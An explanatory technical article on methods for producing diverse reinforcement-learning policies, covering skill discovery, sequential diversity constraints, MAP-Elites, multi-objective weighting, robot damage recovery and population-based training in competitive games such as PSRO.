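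The weakness of the method is that skills can be distinguishable without differing much. Ten skills that each stand still in a slightly different pose could all earn the full reward of 2.3. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) gives an example in which two sets of skills have equal mutual information although one explores far more. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) points out that the reward can even discourage exploration, because a state that no skill has visited gives no evidence about the label and so earns less reward than a familiar state where the skills are easy to tell apart. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows theoretically that maximising mutual information generally leaves out some policies that would be optimal for some reward.

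Recent work mostly keeps the idea of distinguishable skills but adds a stronger notion of difference. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) divides the field into methods based on mutual information and methods that maximise a distance between the states that skills reach. METRA, a leading example of the second group, measures the distance between two states by the time it takes to travel between them, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026). Two skills that stand still in nearly the same pose therefore score low, because the agent can move between the poses almost at once. Later analysis connected METRA's objective to mutual information, so the two groups overlap somewhat.

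Other researchers bring back human knowledge. *COLLIE* (2026) describes guided methods that use prior knowledge to avoid pointless exploration, and *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) uses people's judgements. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) uses competitive games to produce useful movements and mutual information to sort them into a small set of distinct skills. *UpSkill* (2026) applies the technique to language models so that different labels lead to different kinds of answer. The classifier remains useful in all this work, but few researchers now rely on it alone to decide which differences matter.

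### One new solution at a time

Another approach keeps the original reward and forbids repetition. Zhou and colleagues train policies in sequence, and the k-th policy solves

maximise J(π), subject to D(π, πⱼ) ≥ δ for every earlier policy πⱼ

where D measures the difference between two policies and δ is the smallest difference that counts as new. Their method, reward-switching policy optimisation (RSPO), measures how unlikely the new policy's actions would be under each earlier policy:

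D(π, πⱼ) = E[ −Σₜ log πⱼ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The expectation is over episodes that the new policy plays. Suppose an earlier policy takes one of two actions 90 per cent of the time. A ten-step episode that uses only that action scores about 1, while one that uses the other action in five steps scores about 12. If δ is 5, RSPO rejects the first episode and accepts the second.

The agent trains on the original reward in accepted episodes and only on a bonus for being different in rejected ones, hence the "switching" in the method's name. Once all its episodes are new enough, the bonus disappears and the agent maximises the original reward. In harder games, the agent also gets a second bonus for reaching situations where a model trained on an earlier policy's experience predicts the reward badly.

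The more common technique is to add a diversity bonus to every episode, but GX-Chen and colleagues object that such bonuses pull against the original reward and need careful tuning. An experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows this effect in a task where an agent had to reach one of four landmarks, each smaller than the last but worth slightly more. RSPO was the only method tested that learned to reach the smallest and most valuable landmark. When a permanent bonus replaced RSPO's switching, the best policy found went to the second-largest landmark. In two battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, RSPO's four policies all used visibly different winning strategies, while the other methods produced one to three.

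Two of RSPO's developers took part in a follow-up, in which Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, changed the measure of difference. Their method, SIPO, compares the states that policies visit instead of their actions. In one version, the agent pays a penalty at each state s for being close to the states s′ that an earlier policy visited:

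penalty = average over s′ of exp(−‖s − s′‖² / 2σ²)

The penalty is 1 when the states are identical and shrinks towards zero as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. SIPO multiplies the diversity term by a factor that rises while the new policy is too similar to an old one and falls once it is different enough.

Fu and colleagues prove that training policies in sequence gives at least as much total reward as training them all together, if the required distance between policies is halved. Halving the distance limits how many policies an early choice can block. Take any set of policies that are all at least δ apart, and let the sequential method require a gap of only δ/2. Each policy it chooses can block at most one member of the set, because a policy less than δ/2 from two members would put those two less than δ apart. When the method makes its fifth choice, for example, it has blocked at most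 four of the set's five best policies, so it can do at least as well as the fifth best. The proof assumes that every run finds the best policy allowed, which real training does not guarantee, but sequential training also did better in practice. In a navigation task with five landmarks, it found 4.5 of them on average, while training five policies together found 2.2.

In three scenarios from a football simulator, four SIPO policies included about three distinct passing strategies on average. Restarting ordinary training four times gave 2.7 in the easiest scenario, and 1.7 and 2.0 in the two with full teams. RSPO found 2.0 in the easiest scenario. With ten policies in that scenario, the better version of SIPO found 5.7 strategies and RSPO found 2.3. These averages come from only three seeds, so small gaps mean little, but they show that restarts can do about as well as these methods when the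 population is small and a game's strategies are easy to reach.

Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) report in *Trajectory First* that methods with diversity constraints often explore too little in complex tasks such as robot manipulation. Their method first searches over whole smooth paths, which vary more than sequences of small random actions, and then trains policies to reproduce the best paths step by step.

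### A map of behaviours

Quality-diversity algorithms look for the best example of each type of behaviour. The best known is MAP-Elites. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes it in full. The user chooses a performance score and a few dimensions of behaviour, then divides those dimensions into cells. For the delivery robot, the score might be the number of parcels delivered, and the dimensions might be speed and safety. The algorithm then works as follows.

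1. Create some random policies and test them. Place each in the cell that matches its behaviour, keeping only the highest-scoring policy in each cell.
2. Pick a filled cell at random, copy its policy and change the copy slightly.
3. Test the copy to get its score and its behaviour.
4. Put it in the matching cell if that cell is empty or its current policy scores lower. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

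A fast, reckless robot competes only with other fast, reckless robots, so a slow one can survive even if it delivers fewer parcels. Some cells may stay empty because no policy can behave that way or because the search didn't find one. The method needs no gradients, but it does need a great many evaluations (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018, *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*).

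Newer versions are more efficient because they replace some of the random changes with policy-gradient updates. *Structure-Conditioned Actor-Critic Branches for Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews these, along with methods that train one network to produce a policy for any cell the user requests. Such networks resemble reward-conditioned policies, but take a type of behaviour as input instead of a set of reward weights. The user still has to choose the dimensions of behaviour. *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) describes these as defined by expert users, and *Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2026) uses two: how much an agent interacts with its surroundings and how directly it pursues its goal.

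*EliteReplay* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to the training of language models. The algorithm collected verified solutions to 1,000 questions, and eight rounds of targeted changes raised the number of filled cells from 1,132 to 2,708. MAP-Elites and plain sampling were each given 72,000 attempts. Two solutions to the same question used different strategies 66 per cent of the time with MAP-Elites and 46 per cent with plain sampling. On BIRD, a benchmark of database questions, raising the weight of the collected solutions in training from 0.02 to 0.15 lowered the share of questions the model answered correctly at the first attempt from 53.4 to 50.3 per cent. The share with at least one correct answer in 128 attempts stayed between 73 and 75 per cent.

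### Cost, difference and task performance

| Method | Training cost | Who or what defines a difference | Protection for the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policy for each reward | One full run per reward, in parallel | The designer, through the features and the range of weights | None in training; the designer can score and fine-tune afterwards |
| Reward-conditioned policy | One run over many rewards | The designer, in the same way | Only as far as the draws resemble the original weights |
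| DIAYN | One run, plus a discriminator | The discriminator, from any detectable difference in states | None |
| RSPO | One run per policy, in sequence | A formula that compares actions | Strong: accepted episodes train on the original reward |
| SIPO | One run per policy, in sequence | A formula that compares states | Partial: the original reward always counts, alongside the diversity term |
| MAP-Elites | Very many evaluations | The user, through the dimensions of the map | The best policy in each cell survives, however low its score |

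A designer who knows which trade-offs matter will usually do best with weights or a map, because both use that knowledge directly. RSPO and SIPO make more sense when the reward is trustworthy and the possible strategies are unknown. However, SIPO needs a meaningful distance between states, and Fu and colleagues assume that the agent can directly access object positions. DIAYN needs the least knowledge of the task but gives the weakest assurance that its policies will perform the task well.

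### Why different rewards often give the same behaviour

Methods based on weights waste many of their draws because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. Alegre and colleagues therefore consider only weights that add up to one, which removes this kind of duplicate.

Another kind comes from potential-based shaping, a standard way to give an agent hints. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), the potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode, the discounted extras are

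γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + …

and all the terms cancel except −Φ(s₀), provided that the potential is zero at the end. Every policy starts in s₀, so every return changes by the same amount and the ranking stays as it was. For instance, if one of the robot's features is the number of metres by which it gets closer to the door, every route from 100 metres away to the door totals 100 without discounting, whatever detours it takes. Randomising the weight on that feature can't change which of those routes is best. It can still change which one training finds, since a hint may lead the agent to a different local optimum.

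Rewards that differ in substance can also lead to the same policy. Suppose the robot has only four possible policies, with speed and safety totals of (10, 0), (0, 10), (7, 7) and (4, 4). The table shows which policy scores highest for positive weights, first if every direction of the weight vector is equally likely and then if each weight is drawn independently between 0 and 1.

| Totals | Wins when safety weight ÷ speed weight is | Share of draws, by angle | Share of draws, independent weights |
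|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | below 3/7 | 26% | 21% |
| (7, 7) | between 3/7 and 7/3 | 48% | 57% |
| (0, 10) | above 7/3 | 26% | 21% |
| (4, 4) | never | 0% | 0% |

The boundaries are at about 23 and 67 degrees, which gives (7, 7) nearly 44 of the 90 degrees. Ten draws by angle have a 90 per cent chance of finding all three winners, but at least seven of the ten runs will repeat a policy already found. Alegre and colleagues instead choose the weights deliberately, using an adapted version of the Optimistic Linear Support algorithm. It first trains on each feature alone, which finds (10, 0) and (0, 10). It then tries the weights at which these two tie, (½, ½), and finds (7, 7). Two more runs, at the new ties of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), find nothing better, so the set is complete after five runs. With few features and reliable training, this is better than drawing weights at random.

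Losing (4, 4) seems harmless when (7, 7) is available, because (7, 7) is better on both features. Without (7, 7), no other policy would be at least as good as (4, 4) on both features, so (4, 4) would be on the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy beats outright. Positive weights would still never select it, just as they could not select the weaker version of the balanced delivery robot, because (10, 0) or (0, 10) always earns more.

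On a graph with speed on one axis and safety on the other, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum pushes this line outwards until it touches the last achievable point. That point is always on the edge of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make around all the points, so points in a dent are never chosen. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) states this limit formally. Drawing more sets of weights does not reach the points in dents, and neither does a reward-conditioned policy if its input is a set of linear weights. Negative weights reach other parts of the hull. When weights are drawn from all directions, positive and negative, (4, 4) wins about 6 per cent of draws in the original example, but only when the reward penalises both speed and safety.

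An operator could get an average of (5, 5) by choosing between (10, 0) and (0, 10) at random before each trip, but this may not help someone who needs every trip to be reasonably fast and safe. Here, *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) favours Tchebycheff scalarisation, which sets an ideal point and minimises the largest weighted shortfall from it. With an ideal of (10, 10) and equal weights, (4, 4) is preferred to (10, 0) because it falls short by 6 on each feature, while (10, 0) falls short by 10 on safety. Ordinary algorithms cannot optimise the largest shortfall directly because it is not a sum of rewards from individual steps.

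*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested both approaches on a version of Deep Sea Treasure whose Pareto front has a dent. In this standard game, a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. Eleven sets of linear weights failed to recover the front. The Tchebycheff rule also left large gaps, even though in theory it avoids the limit of linear weights. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps track of all the undominated outcomes and uses no weights, found most of the solutions. It also settled after 60,000 steps, while the other two took more than 150,000. Among methods that use a single network, *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) gives the network a target return for each objective instead of weights, and *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) aims to cover the Pareto front with one policy. MAP-Elites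 avoids the problem by giving (4, 4) its own cell, where it does not compete with (10, 0).

### Measuring the difference between policies

How many different policies a method has found depends on the measure. Action distance compares the choices that two policies make in the same states:

D(π₁, π₂) = average over states s of d(π₁(a | s), π₂(a | s))

where d is some distance between probability distributions. State-visitation distance compares how often each policy visits each state. A third type of measure compares payoffs against others: it pairs each policy with the same opponents or partners, lists the scores, and measures the distance between the two lists.

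Fu and colleagues use a small grid to show how measures based on actions or state visitation can mislead. An agent walks from the top left corner to the bottom right. Two of its routes zigzag along the diagonal, and a third follows the edge. Most people would say that the two zigzags are alike, but they often take opposite actions in the same square, so one action distance is 1/2 between them and only 1/8 between a zigzag and the edge route. Under state visitation, two routes that share no squares with the edge route are equally different from it, even if one runs close beside it and the other stays far away. A measure that accounts for the distance between squares gives 5.7 for the two zigzags and 11.3 for a zigzag and the edge route, which matches intuition.

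In larger games, a method can exploit these flaws. Fu and colleagues describe a football team with a player who stands idle at the back during the attack. If that player starts choosing actions at random, the action distance rises sharply, but the team's strategy doesn't change. When they replaced SIPO's state distance with an action measure, SIPO found fewer strategies in both full-team scenarios.

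A payoff measure can give a different result from both of the other measures. For example, two delivery robots that keep to opposite sides of the pavement visit different places, but they score the same if every pedestrian steps aside. If pedestrians always keep left and never give way, one robot passes freely while the other keeps getting stuck, so their scores differ. A payoff measure therefore detects only the differences that affect scores with the opponents or partners in the test, so it needs a varied set of them.

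Researchers still often identify distinct strategies by eye. Zhou and colleagues counted visibly distinct strategies in StarCraft II because they doubted that a suitable numerical measure existed for such a complex game. Fu and colleagues counted passing routes in football after finding that a general measure of how widely the players' states varied could not distinguish the routes. A claim that one method finds more strategies than another is therefore hard to extend to a different game, or even to a different way of counting in the same game.

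## Does a repertoire of policies help when the environment changes?

A robot with a varied set of stored policies can respond to a change in its body or surroundings by trying some of them and continuing with the best. Recovery then takes only as long as the trials. In most of the experiments below, the variety comes from a map of behaviours or a diversity bonus, and only *Walk These Ways* uses randomly drawn rewards.

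### A damaged robot with 13,000 gaits

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested the idea on a six-legged robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals*. They used MAP-Elites in simulation to find the fastest gait of each type, defined by how much of the time each leg touched the ground. Five possible values for each of the six legs gave 15,625 types, and the search found gaits for about 13,000 of them. It had to simulate millions of gaits, but only once for each robot design.

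A damaged robot can't try 13,000 gaits, so the Intelligent Trial and Error method uses each trial to get information about many of them at once.

1. Take each gait's simulated speed as a prediction, with low confidence.
2. Try a gait that the predictions rate as fast or very uncertain.
3. Measure its real speed, and revise the predictions for that gait and for similar ones.
4. Stop if a tested gait reaches 90 per cent of the best speed still predicted for any gait. Otherwise return to step 2.

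If the robot loses a leg, one failed trial of a gait that relies on that leg lowers the predicted performance of all similar gaits. In the example Cully and colleagues examined, some of the gaits that used the missing leg least were still fast.

The table gives walking speeds in metres per second. The adapted speeds are medians over 40 runs, five with each of eight separately built maps.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | After adaptation |
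|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg unpowered | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four damaged conditions, the robot typically needed 8 trials and 66 seconds, and it kept between 53 and 75 per cent of its undamaged speed. The hand-designed gait never adapts, so the table mainly shows that recovering is better than not recovering. Another test is more informative about the repertoire. When Cully and colleagues searched the gait's 36 parameters directly, without the map, they found no gait that worked.

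*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a successor to this method and states its underlying assumption that some gaits that work on the intact robot will also work on the damaged one. This holds mainly for complex robots, such as humanoids and those with many legs, but a two-wheeled robot that loses a wheel has few other ways to move.

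### Keeping every policy close to the best

A diversity bonus can also produce policies that are different but useless. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, deal with this by paying the bonus only to policies that already do the task well. Their method, SMERL, trains on

r + α · (DIAYN bonus) if the policy's return is at least R\* − ε, and r alone otherwise

where r is the original reward, R\* is the best known return and α is the weight of the bonus. In the main experiments, ε was 10 per cent of R\*.

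Kumar and colleagues' theory covers changes that meet two conditions. The policy that is best after the change must have been within ε of the best before it, and it must produce the same behaviour in both environments. For example, a blocked path with a slightly longer detour meets both conditions. They prove that every policy within ε is the best one for some change of this kind, so a set containing all of them would always include the best policy after such a change. But the proof requires at least as many stored policies as there are near-optimal deterministic ones. That number is enormous in any realistic task, and they trained only five policies.

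They tested these on three simulated robots (a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, a walker and a one-legged hopper) with an obstacle, a push on one joint or a temporary motor failure. Each policy got one trial episode, and the best then continued. Over three seeds, SMERL did at least as well as a single ordinary policy and as five ordinary policies trained without the bonus. The comparison with five policies matters because extra attempts help even without deliberate variety. In eight of the nine combinations of robot and change, five ordinary policies did better than a single one. Kumar and colleagues chose ε and α using one of the half-cheetah's obstacle tests, which gives SMERL some advantage there.

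The table shows how the choice of policy affects the score in one half-cheetah run with a push of increasing force. Each policy's score is minus the robot's total distance from the goal over 500 steps, so a robot that never moved would score −1,500.

| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
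| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

Policy 5 performs best when the robot is not pushed, but second worst when it is pushed with a force of 300. At a force of 500, policy 3 performs far better than the others, although it was the worst in training. In the obstacle tests on the same robot, however, policy 5 performs best at every height, so having the other four policies did not help.

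Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, impose a similar limit but adjust the balance between reward and diversity automatically. DOMiNO pushes each policy's average features away from those of its nearest neighbour, and gives the original reward more weight whenever a policy's return falls below a set share of the best, here 90 per cent. For two tasks with a simulated walker, they trained ten policies, tried each for ten episodes after a change, and ran the best for 40 more. The selected policy matched a single ordinary policy under small changes and scored 1.5 to 2 times as much under large ones. This evidence is stronger than SMERL's because Zahavy and colleagues used 20 seeds rather than three and chose DOMiNO's settings on the unchanged task. However, the result is a ratio, so the walker may still perform poorly after a large change.

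Recent work supports limiting how much performance a designer gives up for variety. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) presents URSA, a quality-diversity method that learns skills on a real four-legged robot. When a whole leg failed in simulation, a rival method that kept its policies near-optimal did better than URSA's more diverse set. On the physical robot, URSA recovered from damage by using Cully and colleagues' search to choose among its skills, but this result comes from only two independent runs. However, a diverse set doesn't need to perform well on average. *AutoQD* (2025) counts how many policies still reach 70 or 90 per cent of the original best return when the robot's mass changes. Many don't, and the paper argues that this is acceptable as long as a few adapt much better than the rest.

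### Random gait targets

Margolis and Agrawal (2022) come closest to reward randomisation in *Walk These Ways*. They trained one policy for a four-legged robot, in simulation and only on flat ground. The main reward was for moving at a commanded speed. Eight more numbers specified the style of walking, including the timing of the feet, the stepping frequency, the height of the body and how high the feet swing. During training, they drew these numbers at random, gave them to the policy as input, and increased the reward when the robot's movement matched them.

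Drawing a random target height c amounts to drawing a random weight on the feature h, because the penalty for missing the target is (h − c)² = h² − 2ch + c², in which c sets the weight on h. Margolis and Agrawal multiply the task reward by an exponential of the penalties, so the robot always gains from progress on the task and gains more when it matches the target style.

In simulation, the robot had to cross randomly placed platforms up to 16 centimetres high. It stayed up for 88 per cent of the episode when trotting and 87 per cent when pacing, against 83 per cent for a policy trained without style targets. Its two jumping gaits managed 82 per cent, so a poor choice of gait was slightly worse than the policy that offered no choice. On the real robot, rapid steps helped it sprint on slippery ground, but it fell when someone shoved it, whereas a wide stance and a low foot swing kept it upright.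 It could also crouch under a 22-centimetre bar, which the policy without style targets could not do because it had settled on one body height.

This flexibility reduced performance somewhat on flat ground, where the ordinary policy earned 96 per cent of the maximum reward for following the commanded speed and the four gaits earned between 88 and 95 per cent. A human pilot chose the style during the real-world tests, so the successes show that the policy contained useful behaviours, but a robot on its own would still have to find them.

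### What an entropy bonus protects against

An entropy bonus can make a single policy more robust, without having to choose among several policies. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove this for certain changes in the reward and in the environment's dynamics, the rules that determine which state follows an action.

One of their examples illustrates the result for rewards. Two actions are worth 2 and 1, and an adversary who sees the policy may replace the rewards r with new ones r̃, as long as exp(r − r̃), summed over both actions, is at most 2. The original rewards are exactly at this limit, so the adversary can lower one reward by nearly 0.69 only by raising the other a great deal. A policy that always takes the better action then earns 1.31 in the worst case. With an entropy bonus at weight 1, the best policy takes the better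 action 73 per cent of the time. It earns 1.73 instead of 2 under the original rewards, but 1.62 in the worst case. For every policy, the worst-case reward equals the expected reward under the original rewards plus the entropy, minus log 2, so training with the bonus also maximises the worst case.

For changed dynamics, the theorem gives a lower bound:

min over p̃ of J(π; p̃, r) ≥ T · exp(J(π; p, r̄)), with r̄ = (1/T) log r + H(next state)

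Here p is the original dynamics, p̃ the changed dynamics, T the number of steps and J the return including the entropy bonus. The reward r must be positive. The bound applies to performance on r, but the policy must be trained on the pessimistic reward r̄, which uses a logarithm that penalises low rewards heavily. Unless the dynamics are equally random everywhere, computing r̄ also requires knowing how uncertain each next state is.

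The minimum covers all changed dynamics within a certain average distance of the original, and this limit is at least T times the policy's average entropy. The guarantee therefore covers more changes when the policy is more random. The distance depends on the ratio p/p̃, so it is large when a transition that used to be likely becomes unlikely. Extra noise or a moderate push at each step can be within the limit. A solid wall makes some transitions impossible, so the ratio is infinite and the guarantee doesn't apply if the policy visits the states beside the wall.

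In practice, the bonus can help even there. When Eysenbach and Levine added a barrier to a puck-pushing task, the ordinary policy almost always hit it, while the policy with the bonus used many routes and often got round it. In a peg-insertion task, they moved the hole to the worst position they could find. Both policies could handle small shifts, but only the one with the bonus could handle shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither could handle larger ones.

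Kumar and colleagues also trained their ordinary policies with an entropy bonus, yet in a simple navigation task nearly all of these policies walked straight to the goal. The weight on the bonus may explain the difference, since Eysenbach and Levine found that only fairly large weights make a policy robust. Large weights also have drawbacks. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, show that the bonus can make training fail on tasks that need precise control. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in two chaotic systems, more entropy at first made policies less sensitive to noisy observations. Beyond a certain weight, this robustness kept improving in one system but declined in the other.

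### When all the spares fail together

If each of five policies fails after 30 per cent of changes, and their failures are independent, all five fail together after only 0.3⁵ = 0.24 per cent of changes. But if 20 per cent of changes make every policy fail, perhaps by disabling a motor that all the gaits need, all five fail together after at least 20 per cent of changes. Each policy's overall failure rate can still be 30 per cent if it fails after 12.5 per cent of the remaining changes. The table assumes that these other failures are independent.

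| Number of policies | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 20.002% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 20.000% |

When the policies' failures share a cause, the second policy brings nearly all the benefit, and adding more never gets the overall failure rate below 20 per cent. Each policy's own failure rate is the same whether or not the failures share a cause, so a designer has to test the policies on the same changes to find out.

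In SMERL's results, for example, all five half-cheetah policies scored little better than standing still at a force of 900. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) reports a similar failure in a simulated four-legged robot with four distinct behaviours. With one joint of one leg immobilised, the behaviours succeeded 98, 92, 79 and 2 per cent of the time, so the robot still had good alternatives. Blocking the leg's second joint made the robot fall at once, whichever behaviour it was using.

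The policies therefore need to differ in ways that help with the likely damage. Gaits that use the legs differently can help a robot keep walking after a leg breaks, but not after the failure of a sensor that they all rely on.

### Trials, feedback and a safe way to fail

After a change, the robot needs enough trials to identify a good policy. SMERL used 5 episodes and DOMiNO used 100. Cully and colleagues' robot needed about 8 trials, because its map let it learn about many gaits from each one. A single trial of each policy may not show which is better. If one policy succeeds 98 per cent of the time and another 79 per cent, one trial of each will give the same result about 78 per cent of the time.

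Without trials, the robot has to guess which policy will work best. In the half-cheetah run at a force of 300, the best policy scored −223. The policy that did best in training would have scored −424, and a random choice would have averaged −528.

The robot also needs to measure how well it is doing. Cully and colleagues' robot estimated its speed with an onboard depth camera, whereas SMERL and DOMiNO chose policies using the simulator's reward, which a robot in the field may not have. The robot must also be able to continue the search after a failed trial. In simulation, it is reset after a fall, but a real robot may break or get stuck. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) studies recovery without resets. It also describes search methods that use predictions from simulation to avoid unsafe trials, although their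 safety guarantees depend on assumptions about those predictions.

*Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) proposes stricter tests, in which researchers count every trial on the damaged robot, including failed ones, and keep the cases used for development separate from those used for the final result. Its benchmark allows nine trials on a robot body not seen before, with no stored repertoire. The robot falls back on its ordinary gait if the search finds nothing better.

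### Single policies that adapt

A designer can also train a single policy to adapt while it runs. *LocoFormer* (2025) describes a policy with a long memory, trained on many different robot bodies. When the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it learned to walk on the other three legs. When they cut off its lower legs, it was walking on its knees within tens of seconds, although training had included nothing like this. In very unstable cases the policy may need several attempts, so the robot still needs a safe way to fail.

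*Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) combines the two approaches. It trained separate experts for an intact robot and for robots missing one, two or four limbs, then trained a single policy to imitate all of them, so the robot didn't have to choose between experts afterwards. On the physical robot, this policy moved further than the original controller in three damage scenarios it had not met before, and did about as well when nothing was damaged.

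Another option is to keep updating an ordinary policy after deployment. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026) reports consistent gains from this when robots' masses change, even for a policy that had already been trained under randomised physics.

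## Does a varied population make a competitive player harder to exploit?

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player has only two policies, "always rock" and "always paper", and chooses between them at random. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the player's safest plan is to play paper two thirds of the time. The player then loses an average of 1/3 per round to either an opponent who always plays scissors or one who always plays paper. Any other mixture does worse against one of these opponents, so −1/3 is the best average result the player can guarantee with this population. The table shows what happens when the player gets a third policy.

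| Policy added to Rock and Paper | Best guaranteed result |
|---|---|
| None | −1/3 |
| Half Rock, half Paper | −1/3 |
| 90% Rock, 10% Scissors | −0.30 |
| Half Rock, half Scissors | 0 |
| Always Scissors | 0 |

The half-rock, half-paper policy behaves differently from both originals, but the player could already produce it by tossing a coin to choose between them. The policy that occasionally plays scissors is new, but it helps only a little. Each of the last two policies makes the equilibrium mixture possible. For example, the player can use the half-rock, half-scissors policy two thirds of the time and paper the rest, so that each move comes up equally often.

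Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, turn this idea into a measure, population exploitability:

PE(Π) = the lowest exploitability of any mixture of the policies in Π

In rock-paper-scissors, if both players' populations contain only Rock and Paper, the lowest exploitability a player can reach by mixing its policies is 1/3. This minimum is zero exactly when the population can be mixed into an equilibrium, and adding a policy never raises it. Diversity therefore makes a player harder to exploit only if it allows a safer mixture and the player uses that mixture.

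### How PSRO builds a population

Large games have too many policies to list, so a population has to grow one policy at a time. The standard method is a loop called policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017.

1. Give each player one or more starting policies, play every pairing, and record the average scores in a payoff table.
2. Treat the table as a small game in which each move is a choice of policy, and compute its equilibrium mixture.
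3. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning to beat the opponent's mixture.
4. Add the new policies, play the missing pairings and fill in the table.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when training no longer finds a policy that beats the mixture.

If both players start with Rock, the first best response is Paper. Paper beats Rock, so the equilibrium of the two-policy game is always to play Paper. The best response to that is Scissors, and with all three policies in the table, PSRO reaches the true equilibrium.

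Halfway through, the population of Rock and Paper could guarantee an average payoff of −1/3, but PSRO's mixture is "always paper", which loses every round to scissors, so its exploitability is 1, the same as at the start. Yao and colleagues point out that the exploitability of PSRO's mixture can rise between iterations, whereas population exploitability never rises and, with exact best responses, reaches zero in any finite game.

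A mixture can also look unexploitable when tested only against the policies found so far. If the population contains only Rock and Paper, neither can beat "always paper", although Scissors would. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) splits a mixture's exploitability into what the best opponent within the discovered population can gain and the additional gain available to opponents outside it. Measuring the second part requires searching for a best response in the full game.

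The loop takes a lot of computing time. When Yao and colleagues timed their version on a small poker game, training best responses took 60 per cent of the time and filling in the payoff table took 31 per cent. This is why researchers want each new policy to contribute as much as possible.

### Paying new policies to be different

One problem with plain PSRO is repetition. Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, report that it tends to go round in circles, finding policies much like those already in the population. The usual remedy is to add a diversity term to step 3:

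new policy = the policy π that maximises (payoff of π against the opponent's mixture) + λ · (diversity that π adds)

The weight λ sets how much payoff the new policy may give up to be different. These methods use the game's original reward throughout and do not draw random reward functions.

An early version, rectified PSRO, trained each policy against opponents it already beat, to build on its strengths. Perez Nieves and colleagues show that this can fail. They add a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors that wins 0.4 against each of the other three. Rock, for example, trains against Scissors. It earns 1 and would earn only 0.4 with the new move, so it doesn't change. Paper and Scissors don't change for the same reason. The population never finds the fourth move, although a player who always used it would beat any mixture of the other three.

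Perez Nieves and colleagues instead measure diversity with a determinantal point process, a probability model that rarely selects similar items together. Each policy is represented by its row in the payoff table M, which lists its scores against the opponents. The diversity of a population is the expected number of policies in a random selection from this model:

diversity = Tr(I − (MMᵀ + I)⁻¹) = Σ λₖ / (1 + λₖ)

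where the λₖ in the sum are the eigenvalues of MMᵀ, a table of how closely the rows match. Suppose every row has length 1. One policy on its own gives a diversity of 1/2. A second with an unrelated row brings it to 1, while an exact duplicate brings it only to 2/3.

They tested this on the payoff tables of 28 real games. One table recorded how 888 policies from AlphaStar, an AI system for StarCraft II, scored against one another. A "move" here is a choice among those policies, so the experiment involves no new games of StarCraft. On this table, the method reached the lowest exploitability of the methods compared while using fewer than 50 of the 888 policies. Across the 28 tables, it did at least as well as the existing PSRO methods and came close to zero exploitability in nearly all of them.

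However, the measure also rewards useless additions. In the opening example, a population of Rock and Paper that plays against itself has a diversity of 1. Adding the half-and-half policy raises this to 1.2, but the guarantee stays at −1/3. Adding Scissors instead raises diversity to 1.5, so the measure ranks the useful policy higher, but a method that only maximised diversity would still increase its score by adding blends.

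*Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) combines two measures, and Yao and colleagues set out both in full. Response diversity is the distance between the new policy's payoff row and the nearest weighted average of the existing rows. The half-and-half policy scores zero because its row is the average of the rows for Rock and Paper. Behavioural diversity compares how often the new policy and the current mixture reach each situation and take each action there. It can detect a difference that has no effect on the scores so far, but it compares the new policy only with the current mixture, not with everything the population could play.

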